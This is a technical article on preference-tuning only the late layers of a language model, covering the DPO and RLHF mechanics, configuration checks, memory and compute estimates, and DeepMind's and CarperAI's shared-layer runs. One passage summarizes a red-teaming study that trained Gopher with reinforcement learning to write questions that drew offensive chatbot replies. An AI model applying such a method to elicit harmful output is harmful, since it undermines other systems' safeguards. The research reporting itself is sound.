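# Fine-tuning only the late layers of a language model for preference alignment: what it saves and what the model can learn

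## What it means to train only the late layers

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give the answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The default method updates every weight. Late-layer fine-tuning updates only the weights nearest the output, for instance the last 8 blocks of a 32-block model, and leaves the rest unchanged. This takes less compute, but it may not teach the model the same things. That depends on what the blocks do and how preference training changes them.

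### One token's path through the model

Suppose a user types "Thanks for all the" and the model must predict the next word. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "the" is combined with information about the token's position to give a vector, which is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model.

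That vector then goes through a stack of transformer blocks, also called layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual number at 12 to 96 or more. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

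After the last block, a normalization step and an unembedding matrix turn the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model is decoder-only, which means each position uses information only from itself and the tokens before it.

A late block works with what the earlier blocks have added, and its output goes through little further processing before it becomes words. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token in the early blocks and usually the following token in the highest ones. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (weight tying), so training the output head of such a model also changes its input embeddings.

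### Gradients and freezing

Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the model's output is bad. For each trainable weight, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. To compute the gradient, the software runs the model forward, then does a backward pass from the loss through the output head, the last block, and each earlier block in turn. An optimizer then moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each trainable weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, which together are called the optimizer state.

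Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Freezing a layer keeps its weights fixed, though the layer still processes every token in the forward pass. If all the frozen layers sit below the lowest trained one, the backward pass can stop at that trained layer, because nothing below it needs a gradient. Freezing layers above a trained one doesn't shorten the backward pass, because the gradient has to pass through them to reach the trained layer. This is the practical case for training late layers rather than some other small set.

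### Preference alignment with a reward model

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped write demonstration answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, they optimized the language model against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

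The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Its training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, r₁ and r₂. That probability is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The reinforcement-learning step, commonly run with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), can involve four networks:

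- The policy is the language model in training.
- The reward model scores its finished answers.
- The value function estimates, partway through an answer, what reward the answer will end up with. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), it typically shares the reward model's architecture, and the experiments there started it from the reward model's weights.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start.

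The reference model is used to compute the KL penalty (after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). Training subtracts β(log π_θ − log π_ref) from the reward, where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the answer. Without the penalty, the policy can shift toward text on which the reward model is no longer accurate and get high scores for bad answers.

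### DPO, with one pair worked through

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the fact that the KL-penalized problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

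$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

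The prompt is x, the preferred answer is y_w ("w" for winner), and the rejected answer is y_l. The policy is π_θ, where θ is its trainable weights, and the reference model is π_ref. The log-ratios Δ_w and Δ_l measure how far the policy's log-probability for each answer is above or below the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm.

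Take a single pair with β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities. (The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so values like −40 are ordinary.)

| | Reference | Policy at the start | Policy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −42 | −40 |
| Rejected answer | −38 | −38 | −41 |

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and so is their difference. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 = ln 2, about 0.693. The loss has this value even though the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability, because it depends only on how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference's.

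Later in training, the log-ratio has risen to 2 for the preferred answer and fallen to −3 for the rejected one. The difference is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is now 0.474. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred one). Here that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.378, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

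The loss can fall without the preferred answer becoming more likely. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the loss depends only on the margin. If the policy's log-probabilities in the example had moved to −44 and −45, both answers would have become less likely, but the margin would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.474.

Every DPO run that starts from its own reference model starts with a loss of 0.693, whichever layers are trainable, so results at different depths need to be compared with that number. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, trained different ranges of layers in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured average losses on held-out pairs of roughly 0.656 to 0.692. The highest of these is almost the same as the starting loss. With their β of 0.1, if every pair had shifted equally, the lowest would mean that the odds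 of the preferred answer against the rejected one had roughly doubled relative to the reference, which is a small change for an answer that runs to hundreds of tokens.

### How many parameters, and at what depth

Freezing whole blocks reduces the number of weights to train, but low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced, is more common. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable correction BA, so the model uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share, the rank r, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 trains about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the corrected model initially matches the original, and the loss in a DPO run with LoRA also begins at ln 2.

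Very low ranks can be enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each block of GPT-3, rank 1 scored 73.4% on a task of writing database queries and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and gave a task in a language absent from pretraining as a likely exception.

LoRA determines how many parameters to train, but not which blocks they go in. A developer can put LoRA corrections in every block, train all the weights of the last 8 blocks, or put LoRA corrections in the last 8 only. Discussions of "parameter-efficient" training often conflate the number of parameters with their location, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. A good example is a comparison in *LoRA* that trains GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, to turn structured data into restaurant descriptions and scores them with BLEU, a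 measure of overlap with human-written text.

| What was trained | Trainable parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 354.92 million | 68.2 |
| Last 2 blocks | 25.19 million | 68.1 |
| LoRA across all blocks | 0.35 million | 70.4 |

The table does not firmly support either training only the late layers or spreading the updates over the whole depth. The first two rows show that training 7% of the weights, all in late layers, gave practically the full score, but the third row did better with about a seventieth as many parameters spread over the whole depth. These results are hard to compare because the third row differs from the second in the number of parameters, their depth and the form of the update, and the first two scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

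A matched control holds the number of trainable parameters fixed while the depth varies. Chen and colleagues built one for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks. One run put rank-16 corrections in nine middle blocks, and the other put corrections of rank 5 or 6 in all 28, so that both trained exactly 3.244 million parameters. Any difference between the two runs then comes from how those parameters are distributed across the blocks.

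### Where the practice came from

Training only the late layers of a network is a older practice than language models of this kind. It comes from transfer learning, which uses a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. Researchers who looked inside image classifiers found that the early layers detected edges and corners, while the late layers detected features of particular classes. It therefore made sense to keep the general-purpose early layers and retrain the specialized late ones.

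The idea moved to language with BERT, a model from 2018 that processes a whole sentence at once and that developers fine-tuned for tasks like classification. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, asked how many of its final layers actually needed training. They froze the embeddings and the first N layers of BERT and of RoBERTa, a variant with longer pretraining, trained the rest, and moved N from half the network to all of it. These are some of their scores for the 12-layer BERT, each an average of five runs:

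| Task | All 12 layers | Last 3 layers | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.9 | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

They found that training about a quarter of the layers recovers 90% of the full model's quality. That meant three to five layers in the 12-layer models and six or seven in the 24-layer models. Training only the output layer recovered 64% on average. On sentiment, the 24-layer models improved slightly when 12 to 16 layers stayed frozen.

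The 90% criterion is lenient, though. On sentiment and paraphrase, the 12-layer BERT meets it with no block trained, and a paraphrase score of 81 is about what a program would get by answering "yes" to every pair. Lee and colleagues also excluded CoLA from the criterion as an outlier, although freezing hurt performance most on that task. With three layers trained, BERT kept only 81% of the CoLA score it got when fully trained. On the other hand, they reused the training settings that worked best for the full model, which may have lowered the scores of the partly frozen ones.

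All of these tasks end in a single label or score, whereas an aligned chat model has to write hundreds of tokens, decide whether to answer at all, and respond sensibly to requests that look nothing like its training pairs. DeepMind nevertheless froze lower layers in some of its RLHF runs. One argument that this should work is that preference tuning is largely a matter of style, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it. But a model has to recognize that a request is dangerous before it can refuse it for that reason, and in a late-layer run the frozen blocks do most of the processing that this recognition depends on. This raises the question of whether training only the last few blocks can change the model's behaviour.

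## Setting up a run with frozen lower layers

Suppose a developer wants to run DPO on only the last 8 blocks of a 32-block chat model that has finished supervised fine-tuning. The setup takes a few decisions, most of them simple. But several easy mistakes make the run train more of the model than intended or do unnecessary computation, and neither problem will necessarily show up in the loss curve.

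### From the boundary to the first training step

The developer first chooses the boundary layer, the lowest block that will train. Here it is block 25 of 32, so blocks 1 to 24 stay frozen. Software usually numbers blocks from 0, which makes the trained ones 24 to 31. Some libraries take the number of frozen blocks, counted from the bottom, and others take the number of trained blocks, counted from the top, so the two are easy to confuse. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, write that they kept 8 layers unfrozen, but their settings table lists 8 as "Layers frozen". In a 32-block model, freezing 8 blocks instead of training 8 would raise the number of trained blocks from 8 to 24.

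The embedding matrix has to be frozen along with blocks 1 to 24. If it stays trainable, the backward pass must run through the frozen blocks to reach it, which cancels the saving. Each update would also change the vectors that enter those blocks.

The final normalization, at the other end of the model, has only a few thousand weights, so training it takes little extra compute or memory. The output head is much larger. In Llama 3 8B, it has about 525 million weights, more than two blocks combined. Freezing the head is a sensible default because the last block already writes directly into the vector that the head takes as input. A developer might still train it if the answers need tokens that the model has rarely produced, such as a new end-of-turn marker.

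The decision whether to train the head matters more when embeddings are tied, because the head and the input embedding share one matrix, so training the head also changes the input to block 1. The frozen blocks then receive different vectors, and the policy's activations no longer match the reference model's below the boundary. Stopping the gradient at block 25 doesn't fix this, because training the head still updates the shared matrix. The developer can either freeze the head or give it its own copy of the matrix and train only the copy.

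A run can train the last 8 blocks in full or through LoRA corrections. In one run, Havrilla and colleagues trained LoRA corrections in only the last 8 blocks of GPT-NeoX-20B. Switching the corrections off restores the starting model, which can then serve as the reference model without a second copy of the top blocks.

The learning rate should be tuned again when the lower layers are frozen. Adam moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the scale of its gradient, so with only a quarter of the blocks training, the rate that suited the full model will usually change the output less. It is reasonable to start from that rate, increase it by factors of about three, and choose by the loss on held-out pairs. Anyone comparing two depths should do this for each, because an undertrained run looks much like a run that can't learn the task. LoRA usually needs a much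 higher rate. Havrilla and colleagues used between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for PPO with 8 trainable blocks, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for their LoRA runs, although the LoRA runs used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The KL penalty may need adjusting too. Havrilla and colleagues found that freezing layers kept the policy closer to the base model, in some cases close enough that the penalty could be removed.

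A few checks will catch most mistakes before a long run:

- Print the names and the total number of the trainable weights.
- Check that the first DPO loss is 0.693.
- Run one backward pass. The frozen weights should have no gradient, and every trained block should have one. In a LoRA run, only the B matrices have a non-zero gradient at this point, because the gradient of A is multiplied by B, which is still zero.
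- Check that the vector entering block 25 doesn't require a gradient. Some memory-saving tools switch gradients on at the embedding output, and the backward pass then runs through every frozen block even though none of their weights change.
- After a few dozen steps, compare the frozen weights with the originals. They should be identical. If the developer only set their gradients to zero and left them in the optimizer, they may not be, because AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, still shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

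### Running the shared layers once

DPO needs log-probabilities from both the policy and the reference model. Normally that means keeping two full models in memory and running a full forward pass through each. In a late-layer run, though, the two models have the same weights below block 25 and receive the same tokens, so they compute the same vectors there.

The software can therefore run the embeddings and blocks 1 to 24 once, and keep the resulting vector for every token position. (It needs all the positions because attention in the upper blocks looks back at earlier tokens.) It then passes those vectors through two versions of the top: the one in training, and a frozen copy from before training began. One step looks like this:

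```
# lower:   embeddings and blocks 1-24, frozen
# top:     blocks 25-32 (trainable), final norm and head
# top_ref: frozen copy of top, made before training

batch = [prompt + preferred, prompt + rejected]

with no_gradient():
    h = lower(batch)                      # runs once
    ref_w, ref_l = answer_logprobs(top_ref(h), batch)

pol_w, pol_l = answer_logprobs(top(h), batch)

margin = (pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l)
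loss = -mean(log_sigmoid(beta * margin))

loss.backward()                           # stops at block 25
optimizer.step()                          # updates blocks 25-32 only
optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The function `answer_logprobs` adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and leaves out the prompt's. The developer now stores 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 blocks instead of 64, and the forward pass for each sequence also goes through 40 blocks rather than 64. If the final normalization and the head are frozen, both versions of the top blocks can share them too.

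The shared pass is exact only if the frozen blocks always give the same output for the same input. Some older models, such as GPT-2, use dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so the developer has to turn it off in the frozen blocks.

A simpler option for DPO is to compute all the reference log-probabilities before training and then delete the reference model, since the preference pairs never change. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new answers and the reference model has to score each one. Sharing the frozen layers is more useful in reinforcement learning, which also has more networks that can share them.

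The value function can share the most with the policy. It can be a small network that takes the policy's final vector as input, so that it uses every block of the policy, including the trained ones. The reward model can share the lower blocks only if it started from the same checkpoint as the policy and its own training left those blocks frozen. A reward model of another size, or one trained from a different base, has to stay separate.

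The boundary between frozen and trained layers can also differ between networks. Havrilla and colleagues list 50% of layers frozen for their reward models. Suppose a developer froze the first 14 of GPT-J's 28 blocks in the reward model, then trained only the last 8 blocks of the policy. All the networks could share blocks 1 to 14, but only the policy, the reference model and the value function could share blocks 15 to 20.

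### The early large runs

The best-known large runs with frozen lower layers come from DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write questions that provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. In the reinforcement-learning stage, they froze 64 of its 80 blocks and shared parameters between the policy and the value function. The value function was a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units that took the policy's final vector as input. The reward came from a classifier that detected offensive replies, so this wasn't preference alignment in the strict sense, but the method was close to RLHF and included the KL penalty.

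Before fine-tuning, Gopher's questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, in which Perez and colleagues froze only the embeddings, raised this to 8.7%. Reinforcement learning on the top 16 blocks then raised it to 42.3% with the weakest KL penalty they tried. That is a large effect for training a fifth of the blocks, but a narrow one, since 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

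In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used human preferences to train Gopher to answer questions and back up each answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. They froze 48 of the 80 blocks, which left twice as many trainable as in the run by Perez and colleagues, and kept the same learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. They mention in a footnote that the earlier run froze 80% of the layers, but don't explain there why they changed to 60%. Their reward model was a separate 7-billion-parameter model, so it couldn't share blocks with the policy.

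On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, human raters judged 36.4% of the supervised model's first answers to be both plausible and supported by the quote. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 46.3%. The size of the improvement is quite uncertain because there were only 121 questions and each figure has a margin of error of more than 7 points.

For its dialogue agent Sparrow, DeepMind again froze 64 of 80 blocks, this time in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It froze the same blocks when it trained the reward models. During reinforcement learning, five models with separately trained upper blocks could therefore share one set of lower blocks: the policy, the reference model and three reward models. DeepMind called this arrangement a "hydra", after the many-headed monster.

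DeepMind's researchers gave memory as the reason for freezing in all three projects. The numbers 64 and 48 were engineering choices, and they aren't evidence about which blocks preference training needs.

### Hydra in trlX

The design reached more developers through trlX, an open-source RLHF library from the research group CarperAI. In its version of Hydra, the policy, the value function and the reference model share the frozen layers. The `num_layers_unfrozen` option sets how many layers are trained. The library's guide, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, recommends this option to developers who run out of memory. It suggests starting at 0, which freezes every block, and then raising the value as far as the hardware allows. This advice is practical, but it makes the number of trained layers depend on the available memory.

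One of the library's example runs trained GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. According to Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, the supervised model was both the policy's starting point and the reference, and the policy had 8 unfrozen layers. An earlier training stage can therefore update the whole network, including the blocks that the policy and the reference later share, as long as both start from the result.

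Havrilla and colleagues used 8 unfrozen layers for PPO on the same summarization task, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, human annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries to the supervised model's more than 70% of the time. In a second set of runs on helpful dialogue, the PPO models won at least 60% of comparisons at every size. These results show that updating only the late layers can produce answers that people prefer to a supervised model's, at least on these two tasks. Because the comparison was with the supervised model, they don't establish whether a full update would have done better.

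Training 8 blocks in every model also makes the model sizes hard to compare. The smallest dialogue model, with 160 million parameters, has 12 blocks, so two thirds of them were trainable. The 20-billion-parameter model has 44, so 18% were trainable. Any difference between the two could come from model size or from the fraction of blocks trained.

### What current libraries offer

Many developers now use two Hugging Face libraries for this kind of work, TRL for the training algorithms and PEFT for LoRA and similar methods.

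TRL has had a function, `create_reference_model`, that makes the frozen reference copy. Its `num_shared_layers` setting controls how many initial layers the two models share and keep frozen, according to Hugging Face's *Models*, a documentation page from around version 0.24. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shares the first 6 of BLOOM-560M's 24 layers. The function is meant to save memory, but it returns a complete reference model, which a standard trainer then runs from the first block. To run the lower blocks only once, a developer has to write a custom step like the one above.

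It's unclear whether version 1 of TRL still includes this function. Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* mentions that some model classes were gone by version 0.29 but doesn't name them. There is also less need for sharing now. The stable trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* cover supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods, RLOO and GRPO. RLOO and GRPO don't need a value function because they compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Freezing doesn't depend on this function, since a few lines of ordinary PyTorch can turn off gradients for the embeddings and the lower blocks before training starts.

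PEFT, which implements the LoRA method of Hu and colleagues, has a direct setting for the blocks that receive corrections. For the last 8 blocks of a 32-block Llama-style model, the configuration could be:

```python
LoraConfig(
    r=16,
    target_modules=["q_proj", "k_proj", "v_proj", "o_proj",
                    "gate_proj", "up_proj", "down_proj"],
    layers_to_transform=list(range(24, 32)),
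    layers_pattern="layers",
)
```

Without `layers_to_transform`, PEFT adds corrections to every block that contains matrices with these names. The output head stays frozen by default. Adding `modules_to_save=["lm_head"]` trains all of its weights alongside the corrections, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. If the head is trained in a model with tied embeddings, `ensure_weight_tying` should stay off, its default, because turning it on would also apply the head's changes to the input embeddings. The `bias` option should stay at its default of "none". Its other settings train bias terms that remain changed when the corrections are off, so the model would no longer match the reference model exactly.

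These options make a late-layer run easy to set up, but there is little sign that large developers use them. No model report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe freezing the lower layers during preference training, though such reports often leave out training details, so this is not strong evidence that nobody does it. LoRA may partly explain the apparent lack of use, because it already removes the second copy of the model and most of the optimizer state and still lets every block change.

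## What it saves in memory and compute

Training uses GPU memory for two kinds of data, model state and activations. The model state consists of the weights, their gradients, the optimizer's running averages and any reference model, and its size doesn't depend on the batch. Activations are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses, and they grow with the number of tokens in the batch. Training only the late layers reduces both and shortens the backward pass. How much this saves depends on whether the alternative is full fine-tuning or LoRA in every block.

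### Bytes per weight

A frozen weight takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format. With Adam and mixed-precision training, a trained weight takes about 16:

| Stored for each trained weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight in 16 bits, for the forward and backward passes | 2 |
| Gradient in 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

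The master copy is needed because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Recipes differ slightly, and some keep the gradient in 32 bits, but 16 bytes per parameter is a common count. In *LoRAFusion*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) use this count to estimate that full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs about 1,120 GB for the model state, compared with 142 GB for rank-16 LoRA. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as generating text from the same model.

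Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks of about 218 million weights each, plus an embedding matrix and an output head of about 525 million each, for a total of 8.03 billion weights. Full DPO trains all of them, which takes 128.5 GB of memory, and the frozen reference model adds 16.1 GB. The total is about 145 GB before activations, so the run doesn't fit on an 80 GB GPU.

Now suppose the developer trains only the last 8 blocks, freezes the embeddings and the head, and shares the lower blocks with the reference model:

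- The 1.75 billion trained weights take 27.9 GB.
- The 6.28 billion frozen weights take 12.6 GB.
- The reference model's frozen copy of the last 8 blocks takes 3.5 GB.

That comes to about 44 GB, or 70% less. Sharing accounts for only 12.6 GB of the 101 GB saved. Nearly all the rest is gradients, master copies and optimizer state that the frozen blocks no longer need. If the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance and deletes the reference model, the totals fall to 128 GB for full fine-tuning and 40 GB for late-layer fine-tuning, almost the same ratio.

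### Compute per token

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplication by weight matrices. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, lists the three multiplications that training requires for a matrix W:

$$X_{\text{out}} = W X_{\text{in}}, \qquad \nabla X_{\text{in}} = W^{\top} \nabla X_{\text{out}}, \qquad \nabla W = \nabla X_{\text{out}} X_{\text{in}}^{\top}$$

X_in and X_out are the matrix's inputs and outputs for all tokens in the batch, and ∇ marks the gradient of the loss with respect to each quantity. The first multiplication is the forward pass. The second computes the gradient passed back to earlier parts of the network, and the third computes the gradient the optimizer uses to update W.

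Each of the three matrix multiplications takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. If one unit is one arithmetic operation per weight of the whole model, a forward pass takes 2 units per token and a full backward pass takes 4. The frozen lower blocks need only the first matrix multiplication, so training the top fraction f of the blocks takes about 2 + 4f units, which is 3 for the top quarter and 6 for the full model. However few blocks the developer trains, the compute can't fall below the 2 units of the forward pass.

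DPO also runs a forward pass through a reference model, which brings full fine-tuning to 8 units. If the two models share their lower blocks, the reference model only needs its own pass through the top fraction f of the blocks, which adds 2f. Training the last 8 of 32 blocks (f = 0.25) therefore takes 2 + 4f + 2f = 3.5 units, a saving of 56%.

This estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. A frozen output head must still compute scores and pass the gradient back, which raises the figure of 3.5 to about 3.7. Comparing tokens in attention adds a few percent at 1,024 tokens and more for longer texts.

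Ko's training times provide a check. Ko fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has 32 blocks, on one GPU with a method called PaCA that updates a few columns of each weight matrix. Because so few weights change, the third multiplication costs almost nothing, and the formula becomes 2 + 2f. (There was no reference model.)

| Blocks trained | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 100% | 6 h 4 min (100%) |
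| Top 24 | 87.5% | 5 h 16 min (86.6%) |
| Top 16 | 75% | 4 h 19 min (71.1%) |

The predicted savings are close to the measured savings for the top 24 blocks and slightly too low for the top 16, but the run that trained only the top 16 also lost most of the accuracy gain.

### Caching the boundary activations

The frozen blocks always produce the same vectors for the same text, so a developer can save the vectors that enter block 25 and skip the lower blocks from then on. The remaining work is a forward pass through the top quarter of both the policy and the reference model, plus a backward pass through the policy's top quarter, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 units. Saving the reference log-probabilities as well removes the reference model's forward pass and reduces the total to 1.5 units.

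The first pass over the data still takes 3.5 units because it must fill the cache, so caching doesn't help a single run of one epoch. Over three epochs, the average falls to 2.5 units. Caching is most useful when a developer trains many times on the same pairs, for example to compare learning rates or values of β.

The drawback of the cache is its size. At a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, it takes 8.4 MB for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 1 TB for 60,000 preference pairs (120,000 answers). The two answers in a pair share a prompt, and in a decoder-only model the prompt's vectors don't depend on what follows, so the cache needs to hold them only once. If prompts make up half of each sequence, this saves a quarter of the space.

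Reading the cache shouldn't slow training. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 44 milliseconds to train on one cached sequence, so it would need to read about 190 MB per second, well within what an ordinary solid-state drive can deliver.

The cache limits what the developer can change later. A new chat template changes the tokens and therefore the vectors, and a lower boundary needs vectors from a lower block, so either change requires recomputing the cache. The developer can still move the boundary up, because the software can run the extra frozen blocks on the saved vectors.

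### Activations, and what LoRA leaves unsaved

The formula for ∇W contains X_in, so the software must keep the input to each trained matrix until the backward pass reaches that matrix. The attention and feed-forward parts also have nonlinear steps whose gradients depend on stored values. Blocks below the lowest trained layer don't need these stored values, so the software can discard each block's intermediate results as soon as the next block has run.

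By a rough count, each block in the 8B model stores about 170 KB per token, mostly in the feed-forward part. Four preference pairs of 1,024-token sequences therefore take 44 GB across all 32 blocks, or 11 GB across the last 8. Either way, the scores for all 128,000 vocabulary tokens add about 4 GB.

LoRA does little to reduce activation memory. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) explains that LoRA shrinks the gradients and optimizer state, which leaves activations as the larger bottleneck. When LoRA adds corrections to every block, the backward pass still has to reach the first block, so every block has to keep its activations.

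For the 8B model, rank-16 corrections on all seven matrices in every block add 42 million weights. Those take 0.7 GB with gradients and optimizer state, and switching them off gives the reference model for free. Here are the four main options, with the lower blocks shared in both late-layer rows:

| What is trained | Model state | Activations, 4 pairs | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 145 GB | 44 GB | 8 units |
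| LoRA in all 32 blocks | 17 GB | 44 GB | 6 units |
| Last 8 blocks in full | 44 GB | 11 GB | 3.5 units |
| LoRA in the last 8 blocks | 16 GB | 11 GB | 3 units |

Fully training the last 8 blocks takes much more memory for model state than using LoRA throughout the model, but its activations take less. At this batch size, the totals are close, at 55 GB and 61 GB. Restricting LoRA to the last 8 blocks saves only about half a gigabyte of model state, but it also saves 33 GB of activations and half the compute.

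Saving the last 8 blocks takes 3.5 GB in 16-bit form, while saving the LoRA corrections for the whole model takes about 84 MB. This difference matters to anyone who keeps many versions of a model. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that one server can hold many sets of corrections in memory and generate from them at once.

Many runs also reduce activation memory with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the vector entering each block and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In the example, the 44 GB falls to roughly 3.5 GB and the 11 GB to about 2 GB, so freezing the lower blocks no longer saves much memory. Recomputation requires another forward pass through every block that the gradient crosses, which raises compute from 6 to 8 units for LoRA in all blocks but only from 3 to 3.5 for LoRA in the last 8. *EMLoC* (2025) describes recomputing activations and shortening the backward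 path as two separate strategies for saving activation memory. A late-layer run can use both, but with checkpointing on, its main advantage is speed.

### LoRA's speed in practice

LoRA avoids nearly all of the third multiplication, so without a reference model it should take 4 units of compute instead of 6. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on the Thinking Machines article, gives the same figure, about 67% of the compute. In *FedQuad* (2025), LoRA reduced the time per batch for RoBERTa-large from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds, a 30% drop that is close to the expected 33%.

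Zhu, Song and colleagues found that adding LoRA to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix cut throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. LoRA adds very little arithmetic, but the GPU has to move large activation tensors in and out of memory several more times. Using rank 32 instead of rank 16 made little difference.

On smaller models, this overhead can cancel LoRA's advantage. Ko found that the forward and backward passes of GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), at 1,024 tokens per sequence, together took 437 milliseconds with LoRA and 343 with full fine-tuning. Leaving the corrections out of the lower 24 blocks removes the overhead in those blocks, so LoRA in only the late layers may save more time than the count of units suggests. Training the late blocks in full avoids the overhead altogether.

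### Why a middle window saves less

Training a window of blocks in the middle of the model can take more compute and memory than training a late window with the same number of weights, because the gradient has to pass back through the frozen blocks above the middle window. The backward pass computes no weight gradients for those frozen blocks, but it still has to compute gradients with respect to their inputs, which requires storing some of their activations.

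Let g be the fraction of the model from the bottom of the window up to the output, and f the fraction that is trained. With shared lower blocks, a DPO step costs about 2 + 4g + 2f units. The 2 is the policy's forward pass. The 4g covers the reference model's pass through the window and everything above it (2g), plus the gradient's way back down (2g), and the 2f is for the weight gradients. For 8 blocks out of 32:

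| Trained blocks | Blocks the gradient passes through | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 32 | 8 | 3.5 units |
| 13 to 20 | 20 | 5 units |
| 1 to 8 | 32 | 6.5 units |

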